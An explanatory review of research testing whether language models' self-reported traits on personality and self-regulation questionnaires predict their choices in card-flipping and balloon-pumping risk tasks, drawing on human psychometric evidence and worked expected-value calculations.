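# Behavioural economic games and card-flipping tasks as tests of language models' stated traits

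## Stated traits and behavioural tests: the basic ideas

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to describe themselves favourably on personality questionnaires, as agreeable, calm and self-controlled. Behavioural tests of stated traits compare a model's answers about itself with the choices the same model makes in a task with rewards and losses. Both the questionnaires and the tasks come from research on people. The questionnaires are from personality psychology, and the tasks are from experimental economics and the psychology of decision-making.

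In a simple version of these tests, a researcher asks a model to rate the statement "I am able to resist temptation" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The model might answer 5 and give similarly self-controlled answers to 62 more statements. In a separate conversation, the researcher describes 32 face-down cards, some of which earn points while the others lose points and end the game, and asks how many the model will turn over. It might answer 30. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave these two tests, among others, to 12 models in *The Personality Illusion*, because self-controlled people tend to take fewer risks. A model that gives itself the highest score for self-control but turns over nearly all the cards does not seem to behave as it describes itself.

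If the bad cards are rare and take away few points, 30 could be the best possible answer, and even a self-controlled player who wanted points would give it.

### Traits, self-reports and tasks

In psychology, a trait is a disposition that shows up across situations and over time. Psychologists have long disagreed about how stable it has to be. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, recount that psychologists first defined traits as the same in every situation, then found that behaviour in one situation correlated poorly with behaviour in another, and loosened the definition to allow for the influence of the situation.

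A *stated trait* is a disposition that a model attributes to itself, usually through questionnaire answers. The term does not imply that the model really has the disposition. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) checked models' answers to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. On its own, a high score for conscientiousness therefore describes only how the model answered.

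A *self-report* is a set of answers to questions about oneself, here given on a rating scale. A *behavioural task* scores the choices a player makes under stated rules and payoffs, and does not require the player to describe itself.

### Risk attitude, self-regulation and impulsivity

People often run these three together, and the card example only looks like a contradiction if they belong together.

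Economists define a person's risk attitude by the shape of their utility function, which turns amounts of money into amounts of satisfaction. Someone choosing between $50 for certain and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing gets $50 on average either way. If their utility function is the square root, the flip is worth ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5 units of satisfaction, the same as a certain $25 (√25 = 5). This person would therefore give up as much as $25 of expected money to avoid the flip, and is risk-averse. A function that curves the other way describes a risk-seeker, and a straight line describes someone risk-neutral, who cares only about the average.

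Researchers run into trouble when they treat that curve as a fixed part of someone's character. Blais and Weber report that managers take different risks with company money than with their own, and bungee jumpers can be quite cautious investors. In their own sample of 359 adults, risk-taking varied about seven times as much within a person, across five areas of life, as between people. They think much of this variation comes from how people perceive risk. A bungee jumper may see little danger in the jump and be no fonder of danger than anyone else.

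Self-regulation is the capacity to control one's actions in pursuit of a goal. *The Self-Regulation Questionnaire (SRQ)*, from CASAA, an addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, divides it into seven steps, from taking in information, through forming a plan, to checking whether the plan worked. Self-control is narrower. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* limits it to situations where goals conflict, such as when taking a treat now could mean losing something better later, whereas planning and monitoring don't require a conflict.

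Impulsivity covers several tendencies. *The Many Faces of Impulsivity* (Stevens, 2017) divides them into impulsive choice, such as taking a smaller reward because it comes sooner, and impulsive action, which is a failure to hold back. Impulsive action includes failing to wait, as when a driver pulls away before the light changes, and failing to stop, as when a child keeps reaching for a forbidden object. Even similar tendencies can be only weakly related, such as choosing a delayed reward and sticking with that choice while a temptation is in view. Stevens also counts willingness to take risks as a form of impulsive choice, which is partly why the terms "impulsivity" and "risk-taking" overlap.

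A person can seek risk and still have excellent self-regulation. A professional poker player might stake large sums every night but keep careful records and leave the table on reaching a loss limit set that morning. A person can also be both risk-averse and impulsive, like someone who keeps every penny in a savings account but interrupts constantly and can't get past a checkout without buying sweets. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* makes the same point about teenagers, who may choose a risky activity deliberately and go to great lengths to do it. Calling that a failure of self-regulation ignores what the teenager was trying to do.

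CASAA reports that among 303 college students, self-regulation scores correlated −0.469 with impulsivity and −0.244 with risk-taking, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no relation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 22% and 6%. *A scoping review on self-regulation and reward processing measured with gambling tasks* covers 15 studies that compared young people's performance on tests of planning, attention and similar skills with their behaviour in gambling tasks at a single point in time. Fewer than half found a significant link. Han and colleagues' expectation that self-regulated choosers turn fewer cards is therefore in the right direction for people, but the relationship is too weak to support strong conclusions.

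### The questionnaires

The Big Five Inventory, the standard instrument in this research, has 44 short items that measure five broad traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and persistence), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Its items deliberately leave out context. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) illustrate this style with "I see myself as someone who is cautious" and compare it with an item about intending "to flip cards carefully" in one particular game. The first item covers many more situations but is less specific about behaviour in the game.

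The Self-Regulation Questionnaire has 63 items, each rated from 1 to 5. Agreeing with "I usually think before I act" raises the score, but 26 items, such as "I give up quickly", are reverse-scored, so agreeing with them lowers it. This gives some protection against respondents who agree with everything. Answering "strongly agree" to every item gives 211 out of 315, and CASAA's tentative guide puts anything under 213 in the low range. However, those ranges come from clinical and college samples, and the questionnaire grew out of work on addiction. One item concerns noticing when one has "had enough" alcohol, food or sweets, and it is hard to know what a 4 from a language model would mean there. The questionnaire's developers acknowledged that when they started, they did not know whether even people could report their own self-regulation accurately.

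Blais and Weber's Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) scores risk-taking separately in five domains (ethical, financial, health and safety, social, and recreational), because someone who takes risks in one domain may be cautious in another. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 activities, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). One financial item is "Investing 10% of your annual income in a new business venture", and a recreational one is "Taking a weekend sky-diving class". On a companion scale, respondents rate how risky each activity seems to them, so that researchers can distinguish people who like danger from people who don't notice it. Respondents have to guess what they would do in situations they may never have faced, and Blais and Weber found that they do this by imagining that they could do the activity. A language model has no income and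 can't sky-dive, so all 30 of its answers are about imagined situations.

### Why economists pay for choices

People can claim to be bold on a questionnaire without taking any risk. Experimental economists prefer to study choices with consequences, and the economist Vernon Smith developed the theory behind their practice of paying participants. In *Experimental economics*, Smith (1976) argued that laboratory decisions by "suitably motivated" people can help to test theories of the wider economy. The theory is called *induced value* because the experimenter uses rewards to give value to things that have none of their own.

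Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, starts by assuming nonsatiation, which means that if two options cost nothing to choose and differ only in reward, a person takes the one with more. Suppose an experimenter runs a market in worthless tokens and promises a buyer $3 for the first token, $2 for the second and $1 for the third. At a price of $1.50 each, the buyer gains on the first two and would lose on the third, so should buy two.

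In general, let R(q) be what the experimenter pays out on q tokens, p the price per token, and U the buyer's utility from money. The buyer wants to maximise U[R(q) − pq]. The maximum is where R′(q) = p, so that one more token brings in exactly what it costs. This condition doesn't depend on U, so as long as the buyer prefers more money to less, the experimenter can predict the purchase without knowing anything else about the buyer's tastes.

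In a gamble U does not drop out. Two people who face the same odds and the same payoffs may choose differently because their utility functions curve differently, and this is what makes gambling tasks useful as measurements. The experimenter fixes the payoffs, works out which choice has the highest expected score, and takes the distance between that choice and the actual one as a sign of risk attitude. (It is only a sign. A chooser who gets the arithmetic wrong will also land some distance away.)

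Smith acknowledged that people also care about effort, about what others receive, and about winning for its own sake. Make-believe profits can still work if players enjoy larger ones more than smaller ones, but the results then depend more on who runs the experiment, who takes part and how complicated the task is. The card game in Han and colleagues' prompt is make-believe in this sense, because the model plays for points and nobody pays anything out. Whether points can motivate a model at all is a separate dispute.

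### Convergent and predictive validity

A measure can give consistent results (reliability) without measuring what its name suggests (validity). When 83 people took the Self-Regulation Questionnaire twice, 48 hours apart, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.94, which is evidence of reliability. Validity requires further evidence, and two kinds matter most here.

*Convergent validity* means that different measures of the same thing agree. If a questionnaire and a laboratory task both measure self-control, people who score high on one should score high on the other. Often the two scores are only weakly related. *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* reports that, when the psychologists Duckworth and Kern pooled 282 samples, correlations between self-reports and several classic tasks ranged from −0.02 to +0.18. In one of these tasks, people must name the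 colour of a word's ink and ignore the word.

A test has *predictive validity* if its scores predict something outside the test, such as later behaviour. This is the kind of validity that a company releasing a model would care about. The questionnaire and the behaviour don't have to measure the same thing, and a score can help predict behaviour even if nobody knows what it measures.

### Models and their settings

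A few technical terms come up in every experiment. A *base model* has had only the first stage of training and continues whatever text it receives. An *instruction-tuned* model has had further training to follow requests and hold a conversation. *Temperature* controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Near zero, the model almost always produces the most likely word, and at higher settings it produces less likely words more often. The *seed* is the number that starts the random draws, which researchers can set to repeat a run or vary it. A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

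Much of the variation that researchers analyse comes from these settings. Han and colleagues ran each test 27 times per model, combining three system prompts (one of them empty), three temperatures and three seeds. Because the 27 answers come from one model, they are not equivalent to answers from 27 people. Instruction-tuned models answered more consistently than base models on five of six traits, including self-regulation, and also rated themselves as more self-regulated. The flattering self-description in the card example therefore comes at least partly from the later training.

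### Can a questionnaire stand in for a test of behaviour?

Companies now use language models in financial advice, medicine and teaching, and anyone about to deploy one would like to know in advance whether it takes risks. Testing its behaviour means building realistic situations and running the model through them many times. Asking it for sixty-three ratings of how it would act takes far less work. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) call using such answers to predict behaviour a "cheap proxy". They point out that people also write "be risk-averse" into a prompt once and trust it to carry over to every task. Both practices assume that a single disposition lies behind what the model says and what it does. If that assumption fails, a bank could get reassuring answers from a model and know no more than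 before about how it will trade.

Card games are themselves a proxy for behaviour outside the laboratory. Smith called the hope that laboratory results carry over to the world *parallelism*, and he held that only tests in other settings can show how far they do. Even if a questionnaire predicted card-turning perfectly, researchers would still have to test whether it predicts trading.

Kocielnik and colleagues note in their comparison of questionnaires that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours in people rarely exceed about 0.20. A model whose stated traits matched its behaviour as closely as a typical person's do would therefore still look inconsistent on many single tasks.

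## How well questionnaires and behavioural tasks agree in people

People who call themselves risk-takers take only slightly more risks in laboratory tasks. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 healthy young adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two were questionnaire scores, covering willingness to take risks, thrill-seeking and impulsivity. Nine came from behavioural tasks, including several kinds of lottery, the Columbia Card Task (the card-turning game that Han and colleagues gave to models) and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (each pump adds money, and a burst wipes out what the balloon had earned). The other eight were reports of risky habits such as smoking, drinking and gambling. In nearly all the tasks, people played for real money and could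 double or lose a starting bonus of 15 Swiss francs or 10 euros.

On average, two questionnaire scores correlated at 0.20, two task scores at 0.08, and a questionnaire score and a task score at 0.06. Task scores also barely correlated with risky habits (0.03, against 0.13 for questionnaire scores).

Frey and colleagues then ranked everyone on each measure, from the boldest to the most cautious, and averaged each person's ranks. The averages from the tasks looked almost the same as random ranks would produce. If the tasks had all picked out the same bold people, those people's averages would have been close to the top. How hard someone pumped the balloons barely predicted how they would choose between lotteries.

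People may still have a general attitude to risk. Frey and colleagues looked for a single dimension behind the measures, like the general intelligence that psychologists extract from mental tests, and found one. Scores on it were very stable, correlating at 0.85 among 109 people who were retested six months later. It accounted for much of the variation in several questionnaires and reports of risky habits, but little or none of the variation in the tasks. When the researchers kept only the 13 most closely related measures, no behavioural tasks remained. Among participants who had filled in a Big Five questionnaire about two years earlier, the more open and extraverted scored higher on the general dimension and the more conscientious and agreeable scored lower, though these links were weak.

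Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same gap on a much larger scale in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Questionnaires correlated with one another at 0.41, higher than in the earlier study, and tasks correlated with one another at 0.20. The correlation between questionnaires and tasks was only about 0.1 or less. The problem extends beyond risk and self-control. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, cite average correlations between 0 and 0.20 for empathy, emotional intelligence and creativity.

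### What a correlation lets one predict

Suppose a bank uses a questionnaire to sort its traders into a cautious half and a bold half, then watches them trade. If questionnaire scores were unrelated to trading, 50% of the traders rated cautious would also be in the more cautious half when trading. If the two correlate at *r*, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

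| Correlation | Where a figure of this size turns up in people | Variation in common | "Cautious" traders who trade cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | A risk questionnaire and a risk task | 0.4% | 52% |
| 0.20 | A broad trait and one specific behaviour, at best | 4% | 56% |
| 0.47 | An intention and the specific behaviour it concerns | 22% | 66% |
| 0.77 | The balloon task on two different days | 59% | 78% |

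Studies of language models use the two middle figures as benchmarks. In their comparison of questionnaires, Kocielnik and colleagues use 0.20 for broad traits and 0.47 for specific intentions. The 0.47 comes from a 2001 meta-analysis by the psychologists Armitage and Conner. It covered studies that applied the Theory of Planned Behavior, whose questionnaires ask about intentions toward one action in one setting. Kocielnik and colleagues treat anything from about 0.25 to 0.50 as within the human range for intentions.

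It makes sense that intentions predict better, because a trader who says they intend to keep this afternoon's positions small has already thought about this afternoon, whereas one who claims to be cautious in general may have been thinking about driving. But even a correlation of 0.47 is a weak basis for judging an individual, since a third of the traders the bank had sorted as cautious would end up in the bolder half. Small correlations are more useful for large groups. An insurer with a million customers could use a correlation of 0.20, because it only needs to get the averages right.

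### The card and balloon tasks

Frey and colleagues' averages cover nine different task scores, and the balloon task has a better record than most. *Test-Retest Characteristics of the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* reports that how much people pumped the balloon on one day correlated at 0.77 with how much they pumped it on another. There is also some evidence that the task predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. *Risk Taking by Adolescents with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* cites research in which young adults' pumping correlated at 0.28 to 0.44 with how much they reported smoking, gambling and using drugs and alcohol. It also cites a study in which adolescents' pumping predicted their drinking two years later.

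Those figures are hard to reconcile with an average correlation of 0.03 between tasks and risky habits in a sample of 1,507. The balloon task may be better than the other tasks, but Ju and Wallraven (2023), in *Relationship between virtual reality balloon analogue risk task and risky decision-making*, note that its results are sometimes biased or unstable and that it may not predict real risk-taking. They built a more lifelike version in virtual reality, and scores on it correlated with thrill-seeking and risky driving. The driving was also in virtual reality, so this does not show that the scores predict risky driving on real roads.

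The evidence for the card task is thinner. *Contextual Factors Affecting Risky Decision Making* describes the task's scores as moderately correlated over time. According to *Effects of cannabidiol on risky decision-making and autonomic function*, people who turn more cards also score higher on a questionnaire about adolescent risk-taking and report more delinquency. But *The assessment of physical risk taking* concludes from earlier studies that card-turning is related more to sensitivity to reward than to impulsivity, if it is related to personality at all.

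The same source reports no discernible relationship between people's results on the card task and the balloon task, though researchers use both to measure risk-taking in people and in language models. People who turn over many cards don't seem especially likely to pump the balloon many times, so a model that turns over nearly every card but barely pumps the balloon is inconsistent in a way that people are too.

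### Robust effects and unreliable rankings

Experimenters call a task reliable if it produces the same average effect whenever anyone runs it, while personality researchers call it reliable if it puts people in the same order each time. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) showed that a task can be highly reliable in the first sense and very unreliable in the second.

The explanation is in the formula for reliability, which Dang and colleagues write as

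reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance).

Suppose that in the ink-colour task, known as the Stroop task, a conflicting word slows everyone by about 100 milliseconds. If people's true slowdowns differ with a standard deviation of only 10 milliseconds, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 20, the true variance is 100 and the error variance is 400. The reliability is then 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.20. This task would suit an experimenter studying the effect itself, because it appears in nearly everyone. But because people slow by such similar amounts, the task is close to worthless for finding out who is most easily distracted. If the standard deviation of true slowdowns were 40 milliseconds instead, the same measurement error would give a reliability of 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 400) = 0.80.

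Hedge and colleagues gave seven well-known tasks to three groups of students, 154 people in total, and repeated them about three weeks later. The reliability of the main scores ranged from 0 to 0.82. The Stroop task had a reliability of 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another, even though a large replication project had reproduced its average effect in every attempt. The lowest reliability came from a task with large letters made up of small ones. People consistently respond faster to the large letter, but the size of a student's advantage in one session did not predict how it would compare with other students' in the next. The same students' scores on an impulsivity questionnaire had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91.

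Many of these scores are differences between two reaction times, and the subtraction removes much of what distinguishes one person from another. Counts of cards or pumps avoid that problem, but risk tasks as a group are still unreliable. Bagaïni and colleagues put their reliability at 0.25, against 0.61 for risk questionnaires. Enkavi (2017) also found tasks less reliable than questionnaires when 150 people repeated 37 tasks and 23 questionnaires on self-regulation after about four months. Task scores with such low reliability cannot be expected to correlate strongly with questionnaires or other measures.

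### Two different things, or one thing badly measured?

Perhaps, then, the questionnaires and the tasks measure the same disposition and the tasks do it badly. There are reasons besides reliability to doubt the tasks. Frey and colleagues suggest that the usual stakes may be too small for people to care about. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that skill with numbers can affect a score, and that a tightly structured task may leave little room for personality to influence choices. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found that the relationship between mental ability and risk-taking varied greatly between tasks, and they attribute the differences to how each task presents its options.

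Noise doesn't fully explain the gap, however. In Frey and colleagues' data, a clear gap remained after a statistical correction for unreliability. Bagaïni and colleagues examined why some pairs of measures agree better than others. Reliability explained less than 1% of the variation, while whether the two measures concerned the same area of life explained 11%. Rouder and Haaf (2019), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks*, reanalysed Hedge and colleagues' results with a model that separates out trial-to-trial noise. They found positive evidence that performance on the Stroop task is unrelated to performance on a similar task, in which people respond to an arrow and ignore the arrows around it.

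Questionnaires and tasks may instead measure different things that share a name. Dang and colleagues argue that a task usually shows what people can do when they try, while a questionnaire asks what they usually do. In their best example, people with manipulative or callous personalities do about as well as anyone else on reliable tests of recognising what others feel, but describe themselves as much less empathetic. Both results can be right, because these people may be able to empathise but seldom bother. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* reaches a similar conclusion about self-control and distinguishes six ways questionnaires and tasks differ.

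Tasks may also pick up temporary states. In one study that Dang and colleagues describe, people repeatedly took a short test of their ability to hold back a response. Changes in a person's own score predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, but people with better scores overall did not snack less. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026) reports that scores on a task about stopping an action were largely unrelated to questionnaire scores. Its two explanations are that the task measures a single moment while the questionnaires cover weeks or years, and that the task's designers wanted a strong average effect rather than large differences between people.

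Reports by other people help to address two doubts about questionnaires. Questionnaires could agree with one another because people are consistently wrong about themselves, and their correlation with smoking or gambling could be inflated because people report those habits themselves. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which descriptions by people who knew the person correlated at about 0.5 with self-descriptions but at about 0.1 with tasks. They also cite evidence that self-reported self-control predicts drug use, teenage pregnancy and financial security better than tasks do. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, a study of low-income French schools, questionnaires filled in by teachers had the strongest correlations with students' behaviour and results.

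The evidence suggests that unreliable tasks account for part of the gap between questionnaires and behavioural tasks, but probably not most of it. The rest seems to come from real differences in what the two kinds of measure capture. Whatever the explanation, questionnaires are often the better guide to people's lives outside the laboratory, which counts against the economists' idea that paid choices reveal the truth better than what people say. A mismatch with a card-flipping task is therefore not enough to show that a questionnaire is wrong.

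### What this means for language models

A weak link between a model's Big Five scores and its card-turning is unremarkable by human standards. A mismatch between answers and choices is more surprising where the link is stronger in people, as it is between a specific intention and the action it concerns, or where a model's choices consistently go in the opposite direction from its answers. Too little variation between participants can also hide a link, as it does in the Stroop task. If a dozen models all turn about 30 cards, there are almost no differences for a questionnaire to predict.

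Even if a model's questionnaire answers and task behaviour correlated as strongly as people's do, that wouldn't show that the model resembles a person. The human correlations are calculated across many people, whereas some model studies calculate them across many settings of one model. Frey and colleagues suggest that people's questionnaire answers are stable because they draw on memories of risks they have taken. A language model has no such memories, so its answers must have a different source.

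## Card-flipping and balloon-pumping tasks, and how models take them

The Columbia Card Task measures risk-taking by the number of cards a player turns over, and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task measures it by the number of pumps. How bold a high count is depends on the payoffs and on what the player thought the rules were.

### The rules of the card task

Bernd Figner and three colleagues introduced the card task in 2009. A player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards and how many points each gain card adds and each loss card subtracts, but not which cards are which. Under the rules in Columbia University's instructions for human players, *Columbia Card Task*, the first loss card ends the round. Players may stop at any point before they turn one over. Someone who turns six cards worth 10 points each and then a loss card worth −250 finishes the round on −190. Every round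 starts from zero. Players complete 24 rounds, and the experimenters pay them a cent a point for three rounds picked at random.

The stakes change from round to round. *Columbia Card Task (CCT)*, from the UBC Sauder business school's inventory of decision-making measures, lists one, two or three loss cards, gains of 10, 20 or 30 points, and losses of 250, 500 or 750 points. That makes 27 possible set-ups, or *boards*.

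Figner's team made two versions. In the *hot* version, players turn one card at a time and see the result before deciding whether to go on. In the *cold* version, they choose the number of cards in advance and get no feedback. The hot version is meant to bring out feelings, since a player who has just seen eight gains in a row may be excited, or nervous about losing them. The cold version is meant to bring out deliberation, because players have no results to react to. Someone who turns many cards in the hot version but few in the cold one is probably getting carried away rather than judging the risk worth taking.

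Playing card by card can also change how people work out the odds. *Are choices based on conditional or conjunctive probabilities in a sequential risk-taking task?* reports five experiments with a simplified nine-card game. Suppose one card in nine is a loss card and a player has turned four safely. The chance that the next card is the loss card is one in five, and only that figure matters for the next decision. At the start of the game, the chance of hitting the loss card somewhere in the first five was five in nine. People's first choices fitted the odds for the next card, but their later choices fitted the odds for the whole series. They therefore took many more risks when they began with some cards already face up than when they had reached the same position by turning the cards themselves, although their taste for risk presumably hadn't changed.

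### The card task as a prompt

Han and colleagues gave models the cold version in one short paragraph. They told the model how many good and bad cards there were and what each was worth, and explained that a bad card costs points and finishes the game. The prompt also included the sentence "Your goal is to maximize total points." The model had to reply with only a single number from 0 to 32. To plot the answers next to questionnaire scores, the researchers converted *x* cards to 1 + 4(*x*/32). Zero cards becomes 1, all 32 becomes 5, and 16 becomes 3, which they label "moderate risk".

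Kocielnik and colleagues also used the cold version when they studied how four small models represent risk internally, on the grounds that naming one number in advance matches how a language model commits to an answer. They didn't ask for an answer at all. At the point where the model would give its number, they read off the probability it assigned to every number from 0 to 32, and computed

score = log [P(more than 16 cards) ÷ P(16 cards or fewer)].

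A model that gives both halves of the range equal probability scores 0, and one that puts 75% on the upper half scores log 3, or about 1.1. Unlike a tally of collected answers, the score doesn't depend on chance, so anyone who repeats the test on the same model gets the same result. It also reflects shifts too small to change the most likely answer. But it depends only on how the probability is split at 16, so a model certain to turn 17 cards would look as bold as one certain to turn 32.

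In both studies, the models take the cold version, which is the deliberative format, under unusual conditions. A person can spend a minute on the arithmetic before naming a number. Han and colleagues tested models that don't reason at length before answering and told them to output only a number, so the models had to do any arithmetic without writing it down, which left very little room to deliberate.

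### The risk-neutral benchmark

The number of cards that earns most on average is easy to find, assuming Columbia's rule that a loss card leaves earlier gains in place. Suppose *m* good cards and *L* loss cards are still face down. The next card earns *g* points with probability *m*/(*m* + *L*) and costs *l* points with probability *L*/(*m* + *L*). Turning it therefore pays on average as long as

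*m* × *g* > *L* × *l*.

In a round with 31 safe cards worth 10 points each and one loss card that deducts 250, the first card is worth turning because 31 × 10 = 310 is more than 250. Each safe card turned lowers that total by 10. After six, the remaining 25 safe cards are worth 250, so on average turning a seventh card makes no difference and turning an eighth loses points.

The average score for a whole plan gives the same answer. If the player decides to turn *k* cards, the loss card lies beyond them with probability (32 − *k*)/32, and the player earns 10*k*. Otherwise it is in position *j*, somewhere among the first *k*, and the player ends with 10(*j* − 1) − 250. Adding up all the positions gives

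V(*k*) = (65*k* − 5*k*²)/32.

The average score is highest at 6 or 7 cards, at about 6.6 points. It falls to zero at 13 cards and to −7.5 points at 16. If each gain card is worth 30 points instead, the formula becomes (695*k* − 15*k*²)/32 and the best choice is 23 cards.

| Loss cards | Gain per good card | Loss | Best number of cards | Average score at the best number | Average score for 16 cards |
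|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 250 | 23 | 251.6 | 227.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 250 | 19 | 112.8 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 250 | 14 | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 250 | 6 or 7 | 6.6 | −7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 750 | 0 | 0 | −596.5 |

Flipping sixteen cards is cautious on the board in the top row and reckless on the board in the bottom row, but in both cases it scores 3, "moderate risk", on Han and colleagues' scale.

Most of the boards are much harsher than the one in the top row. On 18 of the 27, the best choice is to turn no cards, because even the first card loses points on average. The best number exceeds 16 on only two boards, so by the risk-neutral standard half the deck is too many cards on the other 25, and 30 cards is too many on all of them. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the number of cards as a direct measure of how much risk a player accepts, because each extra card raises both the expected gain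 and the chance of a loss. That description is fair up to the benchmark, but past it each extra card adds risk and lowers the average score. A player might keep going because they like risk or because they haven't noticed that the average is falling.

The benchmark isn't a standard of good play, either. A risk-averse player can stop at three cards without making a mistake.

### The balloon task

C. W. Lejuez and colleagues introduced the Balloon Analogue Risk Task in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (2002). UBC Sauder's *Balloon Analog Risk Task (BART)* explains that each successful pump earns 5 cents, and that players can stop and collect the money at any time but lose it if the balloon bursts first. Lejuez and colleagues found that how much people pumped helped explain the risky habits they reported, even after the researchers accounted for demographics and risk questionnaires.

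Players know the odds in the card task but have to learn them in the balloon task by bursting balloons. A loss card takes away the same amount whenever it turns up, though drawing one becomes more likely as the good cards run out. Each pump makes a burst more likely and also increases the loss, because there is more money in the balloon.

If a balloon is equally likely to burst at any of *N* pumps, a player who plans *k* pumps collects *k* rewards with probability (*N* − *k*)/*N* and otherwise gets nothing. The average number of rewards is *k*(*N* − *k*)/*N*, which is highest at *k* = *N*/2. With 128 possible bursting points and 5 cents per pump, the best plan is 64 pumps, which earns $1.60 per balloon on average. Half of the balloons will burst under this plan, so a player who rarely bursts one is giving up money to avoid risk.

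Psychologists usually score the task by the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. Millisecond's *Automatic Balloon Analogue Risk Task* explains why this score is too low. If a player plans 32 pumps on half of the 128-point balloons and 96 on the other half, the true average is 64. But three quarters of the 32-pump balloons survive and only a quarter of the 96-pump ones do, so the average over surviving balloons is 48. The psychologist Timothy Pleskac fixed this in 2008 with an automatic version, in which players state their target before inflation begins.

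Kocielnik and colleagues gave models this automatic version. They told the model the reward per pump and that the balloon would burst at an unknown point, asked how many pumps it would make, up to some maximum, and scored the probability of answers above half the maximum. If the model assumes every bursting point up to the maximum is equally likely, half the maximum is the risk-neutral choice, so this cutoff makes more sense here than for cards.

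The balloon scores have another weakness. The researchers could score only answers that were a bare number, and the models gave these 98% of their probability on the card prompt but only 4% on the balloon prompt. The rest went to replies that began in some other way, perhaps with an explanation. Kocielnik and colleagues note that this doesn't affect comparisons within the balloon task, and the share stayed steady when they intervened on the models. Still, a score based on 4% of a model's probability may be a poor guide to the number it would reach if it could answer freely.

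### CogBench's balloons

In an earlier test, *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), models played the balloon task one pump at a time. The task was one of seven psychology experiments given to 35 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of LLaMA-2, all now several generations old. Each model played 30 balloons, ten each of types A, B and C. The chance of bursting on the first pump was 1 in 8, 1 in 32 or 1 in 128, depending on the type, and it rose with every pump. The model was given the results of earlier balloons and answered with one digit, 1 for "skip" or 0 for "inflate".

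The models either never took a risk or risked everything every time, and the well-known models that the researchers examined most closely all earned poor scores. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version behaved in opposite ways but earned the same score. This is possible because a player earns nothing by either never inflating a balloon or inflating every balloon until it bursts.

Coda-Forno and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models struggled to grasp risk. The prompt may have contributed to the results. It includes instructions to earn as many points as possible "without popping the balloon" and, later, to maximise the final score. These goals conflict because maximising the score means bursting about half the balloons. A model that took the first instruction literally would never inflate anything. The answer format could also produce extreme results. The researchers set the temperature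 to zero, so each model always gave its most likely digit. In their published example, the question gives the balloon's number and type but not how many points it already holds. If nothing else in the prompt changed between pumps, a model that inflated a balloon once would have kept inflating it until it burst, whatever the model's attitude to risk.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also had to change the score, because a model that always inflates has no surviving balloons to average. They counted all attempts to inflate, including those on balloons that burst. This gives every model a score, but it compresses the scale. On a balloon with 128 possible bursting points, a player who never stops makes 64.5 attempts on average. A risk-neutral player aiming for 64, the best possible strategy, makes about 48, because many balloons burst early. A player who ignores risk entirely therefore scores only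 about a third higher than one who plays optimally.

The researchers also report that open-source models took fewer risks than proprietary ones when other features were held equal. Because so many models were at the extremes, this difference may mostly reflect how many models of each kind never inflated the balloon.

### What a single count mixes together

Suppose a model says it would flip 16 cards on the board with one loss card, gains of 10 points and a loss of 250. It may like risk, and accept an average loss of 7.5 points for an even chance of winning 160, but there are at least three other explanations.

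The model may have miscalculated or not calculated at all. Sixteen is half of 32, so it is a natural guess for anyone who can't work out the answer in time. Some models may also favour large or small numbers in general. When Kocielnik and colleagues used task instructions to push models towards boldness from the inside, much of the effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity.

The model may have read the rules differently. Han and colleagues' prompt doesn't specify whether a bad card only subtracts its own points or also cancels the points already earned. If it cancels them, the best choice on this board drops from 6 or 7 cards to 3 or 4. On a board with gains of 30, it drops from 23 to 12, so an answer of 12 could reflect caution under the first reading or risk neutrality under the second. The second reading is not Columbia's rule, but it appears in one of the texts that Kocielnik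 and colleagues used to build their interventions, which tells the model that loss cards "wipe out all gains for the round and impose a penalty".

Or it may be trying to do as it was told. "Your goal is to maximize total points" is an instruction. Columbia University's players, by contrast, learn how points turn into cash and are free to decide how much they dislike losing. A model that follows Han and colleagues' instruction should pick the risk-neutral number whatever its own attitude to risk, if it has one. If every model did this without error, they would all give the same answer. Among obedient models, any differences that do appear come from arithmetic or from how they read the rules. (One possible reading is that the model should aim for the highest total the board allows. That means turning all the good cards and hoping the bad one comes last.)

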